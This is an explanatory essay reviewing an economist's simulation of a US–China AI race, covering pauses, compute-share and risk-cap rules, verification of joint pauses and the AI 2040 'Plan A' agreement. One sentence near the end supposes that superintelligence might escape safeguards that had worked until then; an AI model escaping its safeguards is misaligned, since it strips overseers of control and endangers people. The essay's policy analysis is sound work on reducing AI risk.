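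In the simulation, stopping at the start adds almost no risk, but stopping near the top of the capability scale is extremely dangerous. This result depends on two untested assumptions. Gan puts three quarters of a racing leader's hazard in the upper half of the scale, which the leader crosses in only three months, and he splits the hazard equally between holding a capability and advancing. If advancing caused most of the hazard, stopping late would be much less dangerous.

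### Where the inputs come from

At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and a leader with no rival has a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The follower again starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. It gains safety knowledge only half as fast as a racing leader. Computing power doubles every six months.

Gan chose the last two figures. The others come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which offers the 18 months and the 75 percent as illustrations and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. In the same example, a government cap on each company's risk lowers the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan uses the 40 percent to set how productive safety research is in his model, but he treats it as the result of a 12-month pause instead of a cap. When he then simulates a cap, the leader's own risk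 falls only to 65 percent, so the model does not reproduce the estimate on which one of its main inputs is based.

The percentages are therefore no guide to the real chance of catastrophe. They come from one economist's working paper. Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code under his direction, and he checked the output. Comparisons between policies are more useful, especially when they hold under different inputs. For example, a joint pause of 36 months removes most of the risk whether the takeoff period lasts 18 months or 36. The risk falls from 80 percent when both countries race to 2.3 percent after the pause if takeoff lasts 18 months, and from 87 to 10.3 percent if it lasts 36.

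### Pausing at the start

The next table shows pauses that begin at the start of the takeoff period. Each arrival date is the month in which the leader reaches the top of the scale, according to Gan's formula for research speed.

| Who pauses | Months of pause | Leader arrives in month | Global risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 18 | 80% |
| The leader | 12 | 23 | 29% |
| Both | 12 | 23 | 27% |
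| Both | 24 | 31 | 7% |
| Both | 36 | 40 | 2.3% |
| Both | 48 | 50 | 1.5% |

During a pause, the leader moves its research computing power to safety, which raises safety's share from 5 to 55 percent. Because of diminishing returns, its safety knowledge grows only a little more than twice as fast. A 12-month pause still cuts the hazard at each later level by almost 90 percent, though the leader loses some of this gain by moving faster afterwards.

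A 12-month joint pause is only two points better than a pause by the leader alone. When only the leader pauses, the follower spends the whole pause catching up from just below the start of the scale, in a range where Gan assumes that AI cannot cause a catastrophe. It reaches the start just as the pause ends, and the leader then pulls ahead again because the follower's own research is so slow. A real leader could not time a pause this well, since it would have to recognize the start of the takeoff period and know to within weeks when its rival would catch up.

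The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A leader can also lengthen its own pause by slowing the follower. Halving diffusion would lower the risk from 29 to 18 percent, while cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter instead would lower it to 24 percent.

A 12-month pause delays the leader's arrival by only five months, because chips accumulate during the pause and shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to 11. After a 36-month pause, takeoff lasts less than four months. This overhang, which critics of pauses fear, adds little risk in the simulation. Each step up carries the same danger however quickly the leader takes it, and a faster leader spends fewer months at each dangerous level. Speed adds risk only by leaving less time for safety research along the way. If fast steps are more dangerous than slow ones, for instance because people have no time to notice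 a problem, long pauses would leave more risk than the table shows.

### Rules that slow the leader late

Governments could also slow AI without stopping it. The AI Futures Project proposed four rules for American companies in August 2026:

1. A temporary halt to capability research, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
2. Fixed shares of computing power, with at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish. This leaves about 5 percent for capability research.
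3. A ban on using an AI model for AI research until at least nine months after its training ended.
4. A cap on risk, for instance 1 percent a month, with outside assessors who have the same access as employees.

The group would begin with the simplest rule and work toward the cap, which it thinks would be best if competent people ran it. It would use either the second or the third rule, but not both. Gan simulated a version of each rule with the follower racing. The last column of the table below shows how low the leader's catch-up time would fall. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

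| Rule for the leader | Global risk | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Shortest catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 9.9 |
| 12-month halt, all computing power to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | follower overtakes |
| Fixed shares (5% research, 25% safety) | 41% | 11% | 31% | 4.5 |
| Older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 3.9 |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 1.5 |

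The rule that the AI Futures Project prefers gives the worst result. With no follower, the cap lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68 percent. But when a follower is racing, both rules leave the world in more danger than having no rule.

The reason is that these policies slow the leader mostly near the top of the scale. A cap has little effect while the hazard is low, and restricting research to older models has the most effect where new models would speed up research the most. The follower keeps climbing and draws close to the leader at the most dangerous level. It also knows less about safety, so by month 18, AI of the same capability would be about twice as dangerous in the follower's hands as in the leader's, and by month 36 almost five times as dangerous, even if the leader did only its ordinary safety research. In the simulation,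 this danger lasts until one country reaches the top, so slowing the leader prolongs it.

Fixing the share of computing power used for research puts the delay much earlier. With a 5 percent share, the leader needs 33 months instead of 18, but 14 of the 15 extra months come in the lower half of the scale. The upper half takes four months instead of three, so the follower has little time near the top before the leader finishes.

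The AI Futures Project criticizes fixed shares for this and wants the extra time to come late, when smarter AI systems could help with alignment. In Gan's simulation, late months have no such advantage because a month of safety research produces the same knowledge at every level of capability. His ranking therefore deserves less weight from anyone who expects AI to speed up safety research greatly.

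The simulated cap is also cruder than the proposed one. The AI Futures Project would set the cap at a level the United States could reach alone and relax it if China sped up, whereas Gan's leader keeps to its cap even when its rival is six weeks from catching up. The simulation also leaves out that a real cap could reward safer designs or make a company withdraw a misbehaving model. Gan reports only one setting for the cap and one for the rule on older models. His result is a good argument against a rigid cap on one country, but a cap on both would not let the follower catch up.

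In his simulation, slowing research lowers the global risk only up to a point. If the leader keeps safety at 5 percent of its computing power, the best constant share for research is 2.5 percent, which lowers the risk to 57 percent. Cutting research further to 0.85 percent, the least that keeps the leader in front, raises the risk to 72 percent because the follower has longer to cause a catastrophe. The leader can also reach 57 percent without slowing down if it raises safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power by taking that power from serving customers, which reduces its revenue but not its lead.

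### Whether the first arrival ends the danger

All these results assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one reaches the top of the scale. Gan also ran the simulation without this assumption, so the follower continues through its own takeoff period after the leader finishes.

| Policy | First arrival ends the danger | Follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
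| Leader pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Full speed, 25% safety | 57% | 99% |
| 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% research, 25% safety | 67% | 67% |

The assumption accounts for most of the benefit of a joint pause. Without it, nobody stops the follower when the pause ends, and the follower still has to pass through the dangerous levels with less safety knowledge than the leader. Dropping the assumption also moves the very slow leader in the last row from one of the worst policies to the best. The risk in that row stays the same because the two countries finish at almost the same time, while the other policies get worse. A very slow leader gives the follower little to copy, so the follower has longer to learn about safety before its AI becomes dangerous.

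People who are unsure whether the first arrival ends the danger can average the two columns, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Among the policies the leader can adopt alone, the 12-month pause is best if the first arrival has more than about a 42 percent chance of ending the danger, and the slowest policy is best if the chance is lower.

The first column holds only if the leader's AI is safe once it surpasses human scientists and the leader uses it at once to stop its rival or make the rival's AI safe. The leader might disable the rival's data centers, threaten force, or offer safe AI in return for a verified halt. The first two could start a war with a nuclear-armed country, a danger the simulation leaves out. In a full-speed race, the follower would need at least ten months to match a leader whose AI had just surpassed human scientists. That gives some time for talks, but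 the follower's AI would already be dangerous during those months.

The second column also assumes that the leader leaves the follower alone and that the follower keeps going without using anything the leader has learned about safety. Both are strong assumptions. If the follower did as much safety research as a racing leader normally does, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent. If it did only its usual research but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent. The real outcome probably lies between the two columns, because a leader that knew how to make such AI safe would have a strong reason to tell the follower.

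Neither column includes what happens after the leader reaches the top of the scale. The leader could go on to build superintelligence, which might escape safeguards that had worked until then.

### Why a joint pause weakens with time

If both countries stop capability research, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep accumulating chips. A follower that secretly broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it broke the agreement after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The leader would then have less than half as much time to discover the secret program and respond as it would have had on the first day.

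Gan works out when this time becomes too short for an agreement to survive. In his example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that the other side fails to answer in time is worth 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own program and both countries return to the open race. Cheating is therefore better than pausing only if the chance of discovery in time is below 32 percent.

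Inspectors need to be quicker when the follower can catch up sooner. At the start, they can deter cheating even if they take 31 months on average to find a secret program. After two years, they have to find it in 15 months on average. Over that time, each country's cost of monitoring rises from about 0.9 to 1.8, while the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race. The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, and after that the countries would no longer agree to the pause.

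The agreement could hold until at least month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. If the leader needed two months to restart its program, the agreement would end eight months earlier. If both countries also promised to do equal safety research, and inspectors checked that they did, the agreement could hold until month 25.5, because the pause would be safer and therefore more valuable.

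The time to respond shrinks because computing power grows, but the date is poorly supported. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence. His standard for monitoring is also low, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for.

Cheating may also benefit a country less than the example implies. A follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would pass the halted leader, but the leader would still reach the top of the scale first, even if it noticed nothing and restarted on schedule. Cheating would help the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for instance to a military.

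The example also puts the risk at 40 percent if both countries race, compared with 80 percent in the simulation. At 80 percent, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to work. The agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centers immediately if governments let them in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that checking what data centers do appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. This would require special hardware in the data centers and a jointly verified facility that could check computations without exposing secrets. *An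 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would use chip tracking to enforce limits on the size of training runs. These proposals make verification look feasible, but the length of Gan's agreement depends on how much verification costs.

### Plan A

Plan A is the agreement between the United States and China in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how it would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centers that the other side can inspect. They raise a shared limit on capability step by step until the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the best human minds. They then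 stop raising the limit for several years and use this AI to work on alignment.

Gan's simulated pauses come at the start of the takeoff period, but Plan A's pause comes at the end, when stopping is most dangerous for a country that has rushed. A slower climb makes a late stop less dangerous. If the takeoff period stretched from 2029 to 2035 with ordinary safety research, Gan's formula would put the danger of holding the most advanced AI at about 0.6 percent a month instead of 45 percent. The total risk of a five-year stop would then be about 6 percent for a country with the leader's safety knowledge. In this model, a late stop is reasonable only after a slow approach, and only if the rival is bound by the same limit.

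The plan's supporters also don't expect the agreement to last indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten points out that arms treaties tend to lapse, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could use hidden chips to build dangerous AI, though the AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually make such AI possible on equipment too small to track. The plan is therefore designed to finish its work by about 2040.

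Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns about the chips that would accumulate by then. It calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040, AI could improve about 600 times as fast as it would have without the deal. Gan assumes a weaker link between computing power and research speed, so AI would improve 100 times as fast. In both cases, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would end within days.

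To deter a country from breaking the deal, Plan A lets each side destroy the other's computing power. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centers in return, along with much of its economy. The country that cheated might also have already copied its new AI elsewhere. Gan's leader has a milder credibility problem, since it threatens only to restart its research.

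Plan A also makes the two countries more alike. By Forethought's figures, the United States would go from ten times China's computing power to less than twice as much by 2040, and both would publish their algorithms. China might sign because it is behind and would gain from a tie. But Gan finds that agreements between similar countries are harder to keep, because when the two are level, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheated ahead. With his figures, the agreement can start only if a country that cheated would need a lead of about seven months to use it decisively.

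Forethought leans toward freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. In Gan's model, only growth in computing power shortens the time to respond, so freezing chips would keep that time from shrinking. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and AI that improves through better algorithms may be harder to understand than AI that improves through more computing power. Forethought would still let algorithms improve first, because countries could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them.

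A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A covers how to monitor and destroy computing power but includes almost nothing on how the two governments would make decisions. They would have to agree, for example, on when AI was safe enough to raise the limit, and each might suspect the other of arguing for whatever suited its own interests.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that he may regret a scenario in which nothing important happens before a deal with China. He thinks China is more likely to join if the United States has already adopted a good version of the rules. His group says the U.S. government could impose such rules today. One reader of its proposal replied that no existing law clearly allows this and that a new law would take four to six years to put into effect. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency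 laws within days.

If domestic rules come first, the choice of rule matters most while China is still racing. In Gan's simulation, fixed shares of computing power or a higher minimum for safety research would lower global risk during that time, but a rigid cap on risk would raise it. A cap would make more sense once it also applied to China.
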